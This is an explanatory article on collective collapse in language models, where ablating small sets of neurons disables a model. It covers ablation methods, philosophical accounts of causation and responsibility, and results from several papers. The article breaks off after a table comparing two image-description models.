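# Collective Collapse When Small Sets of Neurons Are Ablated

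## Neurons, ablation and the question of collective collapse

A large language model predicts text by passing numbers through many small units called neurons. To find out what a neuron does, researchers often switch it off and look at what changes, which for most neurons is very little. In collective collapse, a model keeps working when any one of a few chosen neurons is switched off, but fails abruptly when all of them are off together. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case with four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Switching off any one of the four raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 17.9 to at most 18.5, while switching off all four raised it to about 1.59 million.

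Collective collapse poses a problem for a common way of explaining models, in which each neuron contributes separately and a group's effect is the sum of those contributions. How serious the problem is depends on what the experimenters switched off, what they put in its place and how they measured the damage.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the working parts of models, write a layer as two additions:

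x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. It consists of units called attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head compares the current token's vector with those of the tokens up to that point, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of transformed vectors to the stream. The feed-forward block works on each position separately.

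Before each block, the layer also rescales the stream. Llama models do this with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Zhang and colleagues leave this step out of their equations for simplicity, and note that interpretability work often does the same. The omission matters more when studying ablation, because the divisor depends on every coordinate, so deleting one very large coordinate makes all the others larger after normalisation.

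Most of the neurons in question sit in the feed-forward block. Its usual form today is SwiGLU, which Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral all use (*Prox*, 2026). SwiGLU has three weight matrices. The up projection and the gate projection each map the normalised stream to a wider hidden layer. The block applies the SiLU function to the gate values, then multiplies each result by the corresponding value from the up projection. SiLU stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged. The down projection maps the products back to the width of the stream.

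### Two meanings of "neuron"

In most interpretability work a neuron is one hidden unit of the feed-forward block. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a unit by three weight vectors: a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector. If n is the normalised stream, the unit's activation is

a = SiLU(w_gate · n) × (w_in · n)

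and the unit adds a × w_out to the residual stream. The activation can be positive or negative, so the same neuron may add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another.

Other papers use "neuron" more broadly. *Compressing What Matters* (2026), which is about making models smaller, defines a neuron as a weight vector w together with the number wᵀx it produces for an input x. By that definition, every weight matrix in the model, including those in attention, has one neuron per output coordinate.

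For the gate and up projections, the two meanings are nearly the same. Since SiLU(0) = 0, setting either coordinate to zero makes the product zero and removes the hidden unit's whole contribution. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) counts only gate coordinates in the feed-forward block, because a gate coordinate and its partner in the up projection share one output vector.

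For the down projection, ablating a hidden unit is different from ablating an output coordinate. In a toy block, three hidden units add the vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3) to a stream of width two, for a total output of (3, 4). Ablating the second hidden unit leaves (1, 3). Ablating the first output coordinate of the down projection leaves (0, 4), because all three units are still active but none can add to that coordinate. In a real model, ablating one output coordinate at one layer cuts off thousands of hidden units from that coordinate of the stream, so calling such an ablation "four neurons" makes it sound more local than it is.

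Qin and colleagues found their critical neurons mainly in the down projection, but they also report masking experiments on the gate and up projections separately, so the wider meaning of "neuron" fits their usage best. Their total neuron count is harder to explain. They report over 1.1 billion neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters, or about 65 parameters per neuron, whereas a neuron of either kind in a model that size has thousands of weights. Perhaps they counted the same coordinate repeatedly, at many token positions. The total does not affect the size of the critical sets, only the tiny fractions that the paper gives alongside them.

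### What takes the neuron's place

Ablating a neuron requires choosing a value to replace its output because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, no output of a component counts as empty. Three choices are common.

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. For a hidden unit, this is equivalent to deleting the unit's row of the output matrix, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) explains. Mean ablation substitutes the neuron's average activation over some dataset. Resampling ablation substitutes the neuron's activation on a different input, drawn at random.

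Mean ablation and zero ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron. If a neuron's activation always lies between 99 and 101, mean ablation changes it by at most 2 and will probably have no visible effect. Zero ablation changes it by about 100, to a value that never reached the later layers in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general point that mean and resampling ablation delete the information that varies across the dataset and preserve whatever is constant. A neuron could therefore matter a great deal as a fixed offset and still look useless under mean ablation.

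Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablation causes damage. The first is deletion, in which the rest of the network loses the information that the activation carried about the input. The second, which they call spoofing, occurs when the replacement value itself misleads later layers, either because it resembles the value for a different input or because it conflicts with the rest of the stream and produces a state the network was not trained to handle.

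To estimate how much of the damage comes from spoofing, they searched for the constant that does the least harm when it replaces a component. Such a constant contains no more information about the input than zero does, so any further damage under zero ablation must come from spoofing. They ran the comparison on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences where it must name the correct one of two people. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation and 17.7% of the damage from resampling. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the typical zero-ablation effect was spoofing. The components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so the figure may not apply to single neurons.

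Ablating neurons had a milder effect in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, where Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads, just before each head's output projection. With half of these neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% under zero ablation and to 50% under mean ablation. Zero ablation did little extra harm, probably because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. A minority do not, and a search for the neurons whose ablation does the most damage is quite likely to find some of them.

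Resampling did far worse in the same experiment, with accuracy between 18% and 27%. This is surprising because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice, since every replacement is a naturally occurring set of activations. Accuracy may have been low partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacements from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text. Resampling can also cause spoofing, because values that are natural on their own input can contradict the remaining activations.

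Zeroing can be less disruptive than resampling. *Through the Looking Glass* reverses the test, keeping a small circuit and replacing everything outside it. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when everything else was zeroed and in 3% when it was resampled. Most of what the model adds to the residual stream at a position works against the token it finally predicts, and zeroing the rest of the network removes that opposition.

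Qin and colleagues ablated neurons by setting them to zero. Until someone repeats the ablation with other replacement values, it is not known how much of the collapse came from losing the neurons' information and how much came from the zeros themselves.

### Perplexity, and two kinds of failure

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the true next token. For a text of T tokens,

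perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity is an exponential, so differences between perplexities are hard to compare. Excess loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity after ablation divided by perplexity before it, is easier to work with. If perplexity doubles, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000, the excess loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Qin and colleagues use the same ratio with a logarithm to base 10, so multiplying their numbers by 2.30 gives the excess loss. They count a set of neurons as critical if ablating it raises perplexity at least tenfold, an excess loss of 2.30. Ablating their four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produces an excess loss of about 11.4.

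The Llama 3 vocabulary has roughly 128,000 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model's perplexity of 1.59 million is twelve times as high. It does worse than a model with no information about the text because it puts its probability on the wrong tokens.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct collapsed as a whole when Qin and colleagues masked seven of its neurons. Asked for the capital of France, it printed a row of backslashes, and it did the same for every other question they list.

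Ablation can also remove a single behaviour without causing general collapse, and average perplexity is a poor way to detect this. Suppose a group of neurons matters only for one token in a hundred, and ablating it raises the loss on those tokens by 5, which makes the right answer about 150 times less likely. The average loss then rises by only 0.05, and perplexity goes from 10 to about 10.5. The behaviour may be gone even though perplexity has barely changed. Studies of single behaviours therefore use prompts designed to test them. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines nine neurons that support the English plural -s. It measures on 100 prompts how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values as the retained subset changes.

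The opposite confusion is also possible. A model that prints only backslashes will fail a test on plural prompts, just as a model that has lost only the plural will. Distinguishing the two requires testing on unrelated text as well.

### The additive account

The idea that each neuron makes its own contribution has a basis in the architecture. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum of vectors, one for each hidden unit, and *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) rewrites the block this way before comparing neurons across languages. The residual stream is also a sum of everything the blocks have added to it. Zhang and colleagues regard this structure as critical for interpretability because it lets an analyst break the model's final prediction into contributions from individual components.

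In its simplest form the additive account goes one step further, from the sum of vectors to a sum of effects. Write D(S) for the excess loss after ablating a group of neurons S. The account then holds that

D(S) = the sum of D({i}) over every neuron i in S

If ablating one neuron lowers performance by 0.02 and ablating another lowers it by 0.03, ablating both should lower it by 0.05. An analyst who assumes that effects add this way can measure neurons one at a time, rank them, and predict the effect of ablating any group without testing it.

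The neurons' output vectors add exactly, but it is an extra assumption that the effects of removing them also add. This assumption comes closest to holding in the last feed-forward block. There, if the divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed, removing several hidden units changes each logit by exactly the sum of the separate changes. Even then, the loss is not quite additive, because softmax is not linear. Ablation in an earlier layer alters the input to every later layer. Those layers apply further normalisations, attention weights and gates, whose response to two changes together need not equal the sum of their responses to each alone.

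The assumption may still be a fair approximation for small effects, but it is not for the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their separate excess losses add up to about 0.09, which would put the perplexity after ablating all four at 19.6.

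## What it means for a neuron or a group to be necessary

In everyday speech, a part is necessary if the machine stops working without it. None of the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is necessary in this sense, because the model still works when any one of them is ablated. It stops working when all four are ablated together, so "necessary" needs one definition for a neuron and another for a group. Being necessary is also different from being sufficient to produce the behaviour.

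Take a handful of candidate neurons and leave the rest of the model untouched. Suppose that the behaviour either survives an ablation or does not. Real damage comes in degrees, so an experimenter has to draw a line somewhere, as Qin and colleagues do at a tenfold rise in perplexity. Then:

- A neuron is individually necessary if ablating it alone, in an otherwise intact model, abolishes the behaviour.
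- A group is jointly necessary if ablating the whole group abolishes the behaviour, whatever its members do alone.
- A neuron or group is sufficient, given the rest of the model, if the behaviour survives the ablation of all the other candidates.
- A minimal set is a group whose joint ablation abolishes the behaviour although the ablation of any proper subset (some of its members but not all) does not.

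A neuron that is sufficient in this sense still depends on everything outside the handful, including the layers that use its output.

### Four toy systems

Each of the following systems has four units, A, B, C and D, and either works or fails. The AND system works only if all four units are on, the OR system works if at least one is, and the two-of-four system works if at least two are. The units in each of these three systems are interchangeable, so whether the system works depends only on how many are ablated.

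| Units ablated | AND | Two-of-four | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | works | works | works |
| Any one | fails | works | works |
| Any two | fails | works | works |
| Any three | fails | fails | works |
| All four | fails | fails | fails |

In the weighted system, A contributes 4 to a total, B contributes 3, C contributes 2 and D contributes 1. The system works as long as the total is at least 5.

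| Units ablated | Total left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | works |
| A | 6 | works |
| B | 7 | works |
| C | 8 | works |
| D | 9 | works |
| A and B | 3 | fails |
| A and C | 4 | fails |
| A and D | 5 | works |
| B and C | 5 | works |
| B and D | 6 | works |
| C and D | 7 | works |
| Any three | 4 or less | fails |
| All four | 0 | fails |

The AND system fails at the first ablation, so it cannot produce collective collapse. The other three systems survive the loss of any one unit and later fail in a single step. The OR system fails when the last unit is ablated, and the two-of-four system fails when the third is ablated. When the weighted system fails depends on the order of ablation: it fails at the second step if A is ablated and then B, but at the third if the order is D, C, B.

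The additive prediction is wrong in all four systems. If a failure counts as a loss of 1, ablating any single unit in the OR, two-of-four and weighted systems causes no loss. The additive prediction for ablating all four units is therefore 0, but the true loss is 1. In the AND system, ablating any single unit causes a loss of 1, so the prediction is 4, which is too high. In the weighted system, the units' contributions to the total are additive, and only the threshold makes the outcome non-additive. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't prove that the neurons were doing anything complicated together.

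The results of each single ablation and the complete ablation are not enough to distinguish the last three systems. Distinguishing them also requires ablating pairs and triples, which is why ablations of such subsets matter in the experiments on whole-model collapse.

### How the definitions come apart

In the OR system, each unit is sufficient and none is individually necessary, but the full group of four is jointly necessary. A pair such as A and B is sufficient but not jointly necessary, because either C or D is sufficient without it. In the AND system, every unit is individually necessary and none is sufficient. The pair A and B is jointly necessary there, but it is not sufficient.

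A unit can be individually necessary even when a group containing it is not jointly necessary. This can happen when units oppose each other. Suppose B blocks the behaviour and A does nothing except cancel B. Ablating A alone lets B stop the behaviour, so A is individually necessary, but the behaviour survives when both are ablated because nothing is left to block it. This cannot happen in the four toy systems, where ablating more units never restores the behaviour. *Through the Looking Glass* found this kind of opposition in real models.

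So none of these three properties implies another for the same unit or group. But a group is sufficient exactly when the remaining candidates are not jointly necessary, because we test both by ablating those remaining candidates and checking whether the behaviour survives.

A system can also have several minimal sets. The OR system has only one, containing all four units. In the two-of-four system any three units form a minimal set, and in the AND system each unit is a minimal set by itself. The weighted system has three: A with B, A with C, and B with C and D. The last is minimal, though not the smallest, because ablating any two of its units doesn't break the system. A search that stopped after finding A and B would miss C and D, which belong to the other minimal sets.

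### When a unit is decisive

A unit is decisive in a given context if switching it off makes a working system fail. A context is a choice of which other units are on, so with three other units there are eight contexts.

In both systems, unit A is decisive in exactly one of the eight contexts. In the OR system this is the context where B, C and D are all off, and in the AND system it is the one where they are all on. The AND system's units look important and the OR system's units look idle only because single ablations start from the intact model, where all the other units are on. "No single neuron is decisive" is therefore a claim about the intact model. It is false in an OR system once only one unit is left, because ablating that unit makes the system fail completely.

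*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections between a model's components into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share to the effect. The paper compares two kinds of intervention, which give different results. Noising runs the model on a normal input and replaces activations with corrupted ones, as ordinary ablation does. Denoising runs the model on a corrupted input and restores the normal activations.

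Removing one input (noising) changes the output of an AND gate but not of an OR gate. Restoring one input to a fully corrupted gate (denoising) changes the output of an OR gate but not of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues conclude that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, denoising recovers complete OR gates but not complete AND gates, and both recover ADDER gates. In the terms used here, noising a single unit tests whether it is individually necessary, and denoising it tests whether it is sufficient.

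Combining the two tests is an improvement, but together they test each unit in only two of the eight contexts. In the two-of-four system, removing one unit from the intact system does nothing, and neither does restoring one unit to the fully ablated system, so all four units would look idle under both tests. The same is true of the weighted system, where even A alone falls short of the threshold. The two-of-four system can be written as an OR over six ANDs, one for each pair of units, but finding this structure requires changing more than one unit at once. Methods that remove connections cumulatively do this to some extent, and Chen and colleagues note that such searches find part of an OR gate.

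### Is a redundant unit still a cause?

An effect is overdetermined when more than one set of the conditions actually present would have been enough to produce it. The working behaviour of the intact OR, two-of-four and weighted systems is overdetermined. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about such effects. In one example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Neither fire passes this test, as Wright and Puppe (2016) point out in *Causation*, because the other would have burned the house anyway. Ablating one neuron in an intact model is also a but-for test, so it can miss a neuron's contribution when the remaining neurons are enough to produce the behaviour.

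Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, begins with a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. Nor was it sufficient, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. Mackie calls it an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y,

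(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. Unit A of the two-of-four system fits exactly, with B as X and the other five pairs as Y. In the AND system there is no Y, and in the OR system there is no X. Mackie treats these as limiting cases and says that A is "at least" an INUS condition in all of them.

But Mackie normally requires more to say that A actually caused P on some occasion. A and X must have been present, and every sufficient condition that does not include A must have been absent. A does not qualify in the intact two-of-four system, because C and D are on, but it does once they are off.

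Requiring a cause to be necessary gives an awkward result when two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment. Each is redundant given the other, so neither caused his death. Mackie accepts this. He replies that people do hesitate to call either bullet the cause, that the pair together was not redundant, and that anyone who wishes may add a rule that counts each bullet as a cause. Wright and Puppe find it illogical to call the pair a cause while denying that either member is one. They also object to testing conditions together, since a pair made up of a true cause and an irrelevant condition can pass the test too. Likewise, if an idle neuron is added to a jointly necessary group, the larger group is still jointly necessary. Requiring a minimal set removes the idle neuron, but it does not settle whether the remaining neurons are individually causes.

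Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, argues that two fires can both be causes of a house's destruction even if either alone would have destroyed it. Under his NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the outcome. The element must be necessary for the set to be sufficient, but it need not be necessary for the outcome. Each fire forms a sufficient set with oxygen, fuel and a house, and removing that fire makes the set insufficient. Wright also considers seven polluters who each discharge one unit when five units would do the damage. Removing any one polluter would not prevent the damage, but each belongs to a group of five that is just large enough to cause it.

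The NESS test counts every unit in every toy system as a cause of the working behaviour, but would not count an extra unit connected to nothing. It therefore distinguishes units that contribute to the behaviour from units that don't, even where ablating any single unit has no effect. It does not distinguish an AND system from an OR system, so it is of little help in predicting what an ablation will do.

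The usual objection to NESS is pre-emption, where one cause cuts another short before it can produce the effect. Suppose a woman drinks a lethal dose of poison, but someone kills her with an axe before it works. The dose was enough to kill, so it seems to belong to a sufficient set, yet the poison did not kill her. Fumerton and Kress (2001) discuss this problem in *Causation and the Law*. Wright and Puppe reply that a set is causally sufficient only if all the conditions in the relevant causal law were met. The axe killed her before the conditions for death by poison were all met. This reply works, but it requires knowing the steps between cause and effect. A backup component that becomes active only after damage is more like the poison than like a merging fire, and a table of ablation outcomes is not enough to tell the two apart.

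Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, build those intermediate steps into their definition. They represent a situation as a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that fixes its value from the others. Roughly, X is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- Both X and the outcome actually occurred.
- Under some contingency, meaning some setting of other variables, the outcome depends on X. With X in place the outcome must still occur under that contingency, even when any of the variables along the path from X return to their actual values.
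- No part of X would do as well on its own.

For unit A in the OR system, the contingency is that B, C and D are off. The system then works with A and fails without it, so A is a cause.

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, shows how the causal path matters with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, it is an OR system, in which either throw is enough to break the bottle, and both throws are causes. If the model also includes whether each rock hits, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's rock in fact hit nothing, and with that fact held fixed, his throw makes no difference to the bottle even if Suzy does not throw. Both models give the same outcome for every combination of throws. Two neurons could likewise show the same ablation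 results whether both drive the behaviour at once or one takes over only when the other fails.

One objection to this definition is that it permits far-fetched contingencies. For instance, setting B, C and D all to zero risks the spoofing that Li and Janson describe, and A's behavior under those conditions may reveal little about what it normally does. Halpern and Pearl responded by restricting which contingencies count. Halpern (2008) later concluded that equations alone were not enough and, in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, combined them with a theory of what is normal. For neurons, this again raises the question of which replacement value to use.

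Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) tightened the definition again by letting a contingency hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Many everyday causes then become parts of causes. In the intact OR system, the cause of the working behaviour is all four units together. In the two-of-four system, any three units are a cause. In both systems the causes are exactly the minimal sets, so under this definition the group is the cause and a neuron is part of it.

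### Degree of responsibility

All of these definitions give a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern add a number, which they call the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the unit. A unit that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, the outcome already depends on each of the six winning votes, so k is 0 and each vote's responsibility is 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before the outcome depends on any one vote for the winner, so k is 5 and the responsibility is 1/6. In the toy systems, the changes are ablations of other units.

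| System | Unit | k | Responsibility | Contexts in which the unit is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | any | 0 | 1 | 1 of 8 |
| OR | any | 3 | 1/4 | 1 of 8 |
| Two-of-four | any | 2 | 1/3 | 3 of 8 |
| Weighted | A | 1 | 1/2 | 5 of 8 |
| Weighted | B | 1 | 1/2 | 3 of 8 |
| Weighted | C | 1 | 1/2 | 3 of 8 |
| Weighted | D | 2 | 1/3 | 1 of 8 |

D's responsibility is 1/3 because D becomes critical only after two other units are ablated. With every unit on, the total is 10, and ablating D leaves 9. Ablating any one other unit first does not make D critical. Ablating both B and C first leaves exactly 5, and ablating D then lowers the total to 4.

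For a system that needs m units out of n, the same reasoning gives each unit a responsibility of 1/(n − m + 1). Wright's polluters, with five needed out of seven, each have a responsibility of 1/3. More generally, as long as ablating more units never helps, a unit's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains it. If that condition holds and the four Llama neurons form a minimal set, each has a responsibility of at least 1/4. A neuron's responsibility could be higher if it also belongs to a smaller minimal set that nobody has found, but it cannot reach 1 because no single ablation causes collapse.

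Responsibility can be read as a measure of fault tolerance. Chockler and Halpern note that if three components can each satisfy a requirement, each has a responsibility of 1/3 and the system tolerates any two failures. When components are unequal, the highest responsibility indicates the system's fault tolerance. In the weighted system, unit D has a responsibility of 1/3, but the system does not tolerate the loss of both A and B. Its highest responsibility is 1/2, so it is only guaranteed to tolerate a single failure.

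These values are difficult to calculate for a large network. The computation is hard in the worst case even when every variable is binary, and a search that finds one small critical set gives only a lower bound on its members' responsibility.

The measure also ignores how much each unit contributes. Chockler and Halpern raise this objection themselves, using the example of a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They assign each person a value of 1/2. By their own definition the value should be 1, since the porch would have held if either load had been absent. Either way, the two people get equal values, but many people would blame the first person more.

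They fix this by giving each variable a weight. A unit's responsibility is then its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other units that must change first. In the weighted toy system, A gets 2/3, B 1/2, C 1/3 and D 1/6, in proportion to their contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

That is only a partial solution. B contributes more than C, but swapping them would leave every "works" and "fails" in the weighted system's table unchanged, so an experiment that records only whether the behaviour survives cannot detect the difference. The weights have to come from another measurement, such as the size of the activations or a graded measure of damage.

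## Experiments in which a few neurons disable a whole model

A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs and some 4 × 10²² groups of four, so researchers can't test every group to find a minimal set in a real model. Instead, they give each neuron a score that is quick to compute, rank the neurons by it, and switch them off in that order until the model breaks.

Three teams have found small sets of neurons whose joint ablation makes a whole model collapse. Qin and colleagues searched 21 text models. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, searched two models that describe images. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched 19 models for what they call keystone neurons. The evidence that the damage is collective, with no single neuron responsible, comes from two small models.

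### Ranking neurons by sensitivity to noise

Qin and colleagues start from a 30-token passage of Wikipedia text. They run the model on it and record every neuron's activation. Then they add random noise to the input vectors, run the model again and record how far each activation moves. After 100 noisy runs, each neuron s has the score

importance(s) = average over the runs of |clean activation of s − noisy activation of s|

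This score does not correct for a neuron's usual activation. A neuron whose activation is usually 1,000 and changes by 5% scores 50, while one whose activation is usually 1 and doubles scores only 1. The ranking therefore favours neurons with very large activations.

In the second stage, they zero the top neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity on the passage has risen tenfold. They then measure the damage from zeroing that set on two larger collections of text, WikiText-103 and C4.

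They call this the minimal set, but the procedure only finds the shortest stretch of the ranking that crosses the threshold. The last neuron added must matter, because the model had not crossed the threshold without it, but any of the earlier ones may be unnecessary. In the weighted toy system, if the ranking runs C, D, A, the total falls from 10 to 8, then to 7, then to 3. The search returns all three units, although ablating A and C would have been enough. The set sizes in the paper are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of neurons needed.

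### Outcomes in 21 models

The sets range from 3 to 45 neurons. These eight models show the spread, with perplexity measured on WikiText-103:

| Model | Neurons ablated | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.58 | 2.36 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.18 | 1.76 million |
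| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

A model's size poorly predicts how many neurons must be ablated to disable it. Disabling the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 models took three neurons each, while disabling the 32-billion-parameter version took 45.

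The damage varies even more than the set sizes. Gemma-7B's excess loss is about 48, while Qwen2.5-32B's is 2.6. "Collapse" is too strong a word for what happened to Qwen2.5-32B. Its perplexity of 101 is bad, but guessing evenly over the vocabulary would give more than 100,000. When Qin and colleagues tried to raise this model's perplexity a hundredfold, their search passed 1,000 neurons without reaching that target.

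Gemma-7B's perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude. The perplexity of a 72-billion-parameter model, about ten times the size, rose about 2,200-fold, or a little over three orders of magnitude. Qin and colleagues mistakenly attribute the larger increase to the 72-billion-parameter model in their abstract, where they write that it can collapse "with perplexity increasing by up to 20 orders of magnitude".

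With a few neurons ablated, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered simple questions with a jumble of symbols and Chinese characters. It and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored exactly zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues ran, although some of those tests give credit only for output in the right format.

The critical neurons also seem to be stable across a model family. Masking the seven neurons from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in the older base model Llama-3-70B raised its perplexity from 4.35 to 33 million, which is worse than the effect on the Instruct model itself. The dependence on these neurons therefore probably arises in pretraining and survives fine-tuning. The choice of passage used in the search mattered little once it was long enough. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, sixteen passages in five languages each gave three critical neurons, and Qin and colleagues state that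 they were the same three every time. With passages of fewer than ten tokens, the search was unstable and returned between 10 and 39 neurons for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead of the usual seven.

In three small models, the damage was almost identical whether the computer stored numbers with 16, 32 or 64 bits, so rounding error is not the cause.

### Ablating every subset

For two models, Qin and colleagues went further and ablated every possible subset of the four critical neurons, which they number 0 to 3. This is the most informative experiment in the paper. The table gives perplexity after each ablation:

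| Neurons ablated | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| 0 | 18.48 | 13.67 |
| 1 | 18.31 | 13.67 |
| 2 | 18.42 | 13.54 |
| 3 | 18.12 | 13.44 |
| 0 and 1 | 19.57 | 14.16 |
| 0 and 2 | 19.68 | 13.98 |
| 0 and 3 | 19.19 | 14.02 |
| 1 and 2 | 19.39 | 13.96 |
| 1 and 3 | 18.98 | 14.19 |
| 2 and 3 | 19.08 | 13.86 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 24.85 | 18.62 |
| 0, 1 and 3 | 23.83 | 17.78 |
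| 0, 2 and 3 | 23.46 | 15.39 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 22.69 | 30.22 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The 1B model's perplexity remains below 25 as long as any one of its four neurons stays on. By the tenfold rule, removing any three of the four neurons breaks neither model, so each model's four neurons form a minimal set. Both sets behave much like the OR system.

The match is imperfect because the damage is graded. In the 1B model, ablating a pair raises perplexity by 1 to 2 points and ablating a triple raises it by 5 to 7, so the damage was already accelerating before the collapse. The 3B model's neurons also differ in importance. Perplexity is 15.4 when neuron 1 is the only one left and 30.2, more than double the baseline, when neuron 0 is. Ablating neuron 3 alone very slightly improves the model.

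The four critical neurons seem to work in parallel. Any one of them can keep the model working, though some do so better than others. Qin and colleagues suggest instead that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on input from the others. Their table counts against this, because removing one neuron from such a circuit would disable the rest, and the model would fail at the first ablation, as the AND system does.

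Qin and colleagues ran the full test only on these two models, which have 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the other 19, they masked the neurons cumulatively, in rank order. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the 19, was asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with the first neuron masked. With two masked, the probability fell to 0.46, but "Paris" was still the top answer. With three masked, it fell to 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens were more likely.

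This looks like collective collapse, but a cumulative run over three neurons tests only three of their seven subsets. It never masks the third neuron alone, so that neuron might have disabled the model without the other two. This is a real possibility, since Qin and colleagues themselves cite earlier work on "super weights", single parameters in the down projection whose removal can do catastrophic damage. For these 19 models, the evidence therefore shows that the set is jointly necessary but leaves open whether any one neuron is individually necessary.

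Closing the gap would take little compute. Six of the 19 models have sets of three neurons, and four more ablations for each model would complete their tables. The set of 45 has 35 trillion subsets, but only a few would need testing. Forty-five single ablations would show whether any member is individually necessary. Another 45, each masking all but one member, would show whether the set is minimal, provided that masking more neurons never repairs the model.

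### How the choice of score affects the count

The number of neurons a search returns depends on how well its score identifies the critical ones. This matters for the most striking comparison in Lu and colleagues, which involves LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B. Both models join an image encoder to a language model of about 7 billion parameters.

Lu and colleagues asked both models to describe photographs from ten categories, such as dogs, trains and cups, using 300 photographs of each. They scored every neuron with

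importance = average of |gradient|^α × |activation|

where the gradient measures how strongly a small change in the neuron would alter the model's loss. They then masked neurons from the top of the ranking and tested the damaged model on 100 further photographs per category. They measured perplexity on the descriptions that the intact model had written, which is why it starts near 2. They also used a CLIP score, which rates how well a description matches its image. It is around 30 for the intact models, and random pairs of image and text score between 15 and 22.

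| Model | Part of the feed-forward block | Neurons masked at collapse | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | gate projection | 5 | 7,210 to 10,200 |
| LLaVA | down projection | 4 | 10,800 to 22,100 |
| InstructBLIP | gate projection | 1,200 to 10,600 | 63 to 355 |
| InstructBLIP | down projection | 1,000 to 14,400 | 901 to 10,800 |

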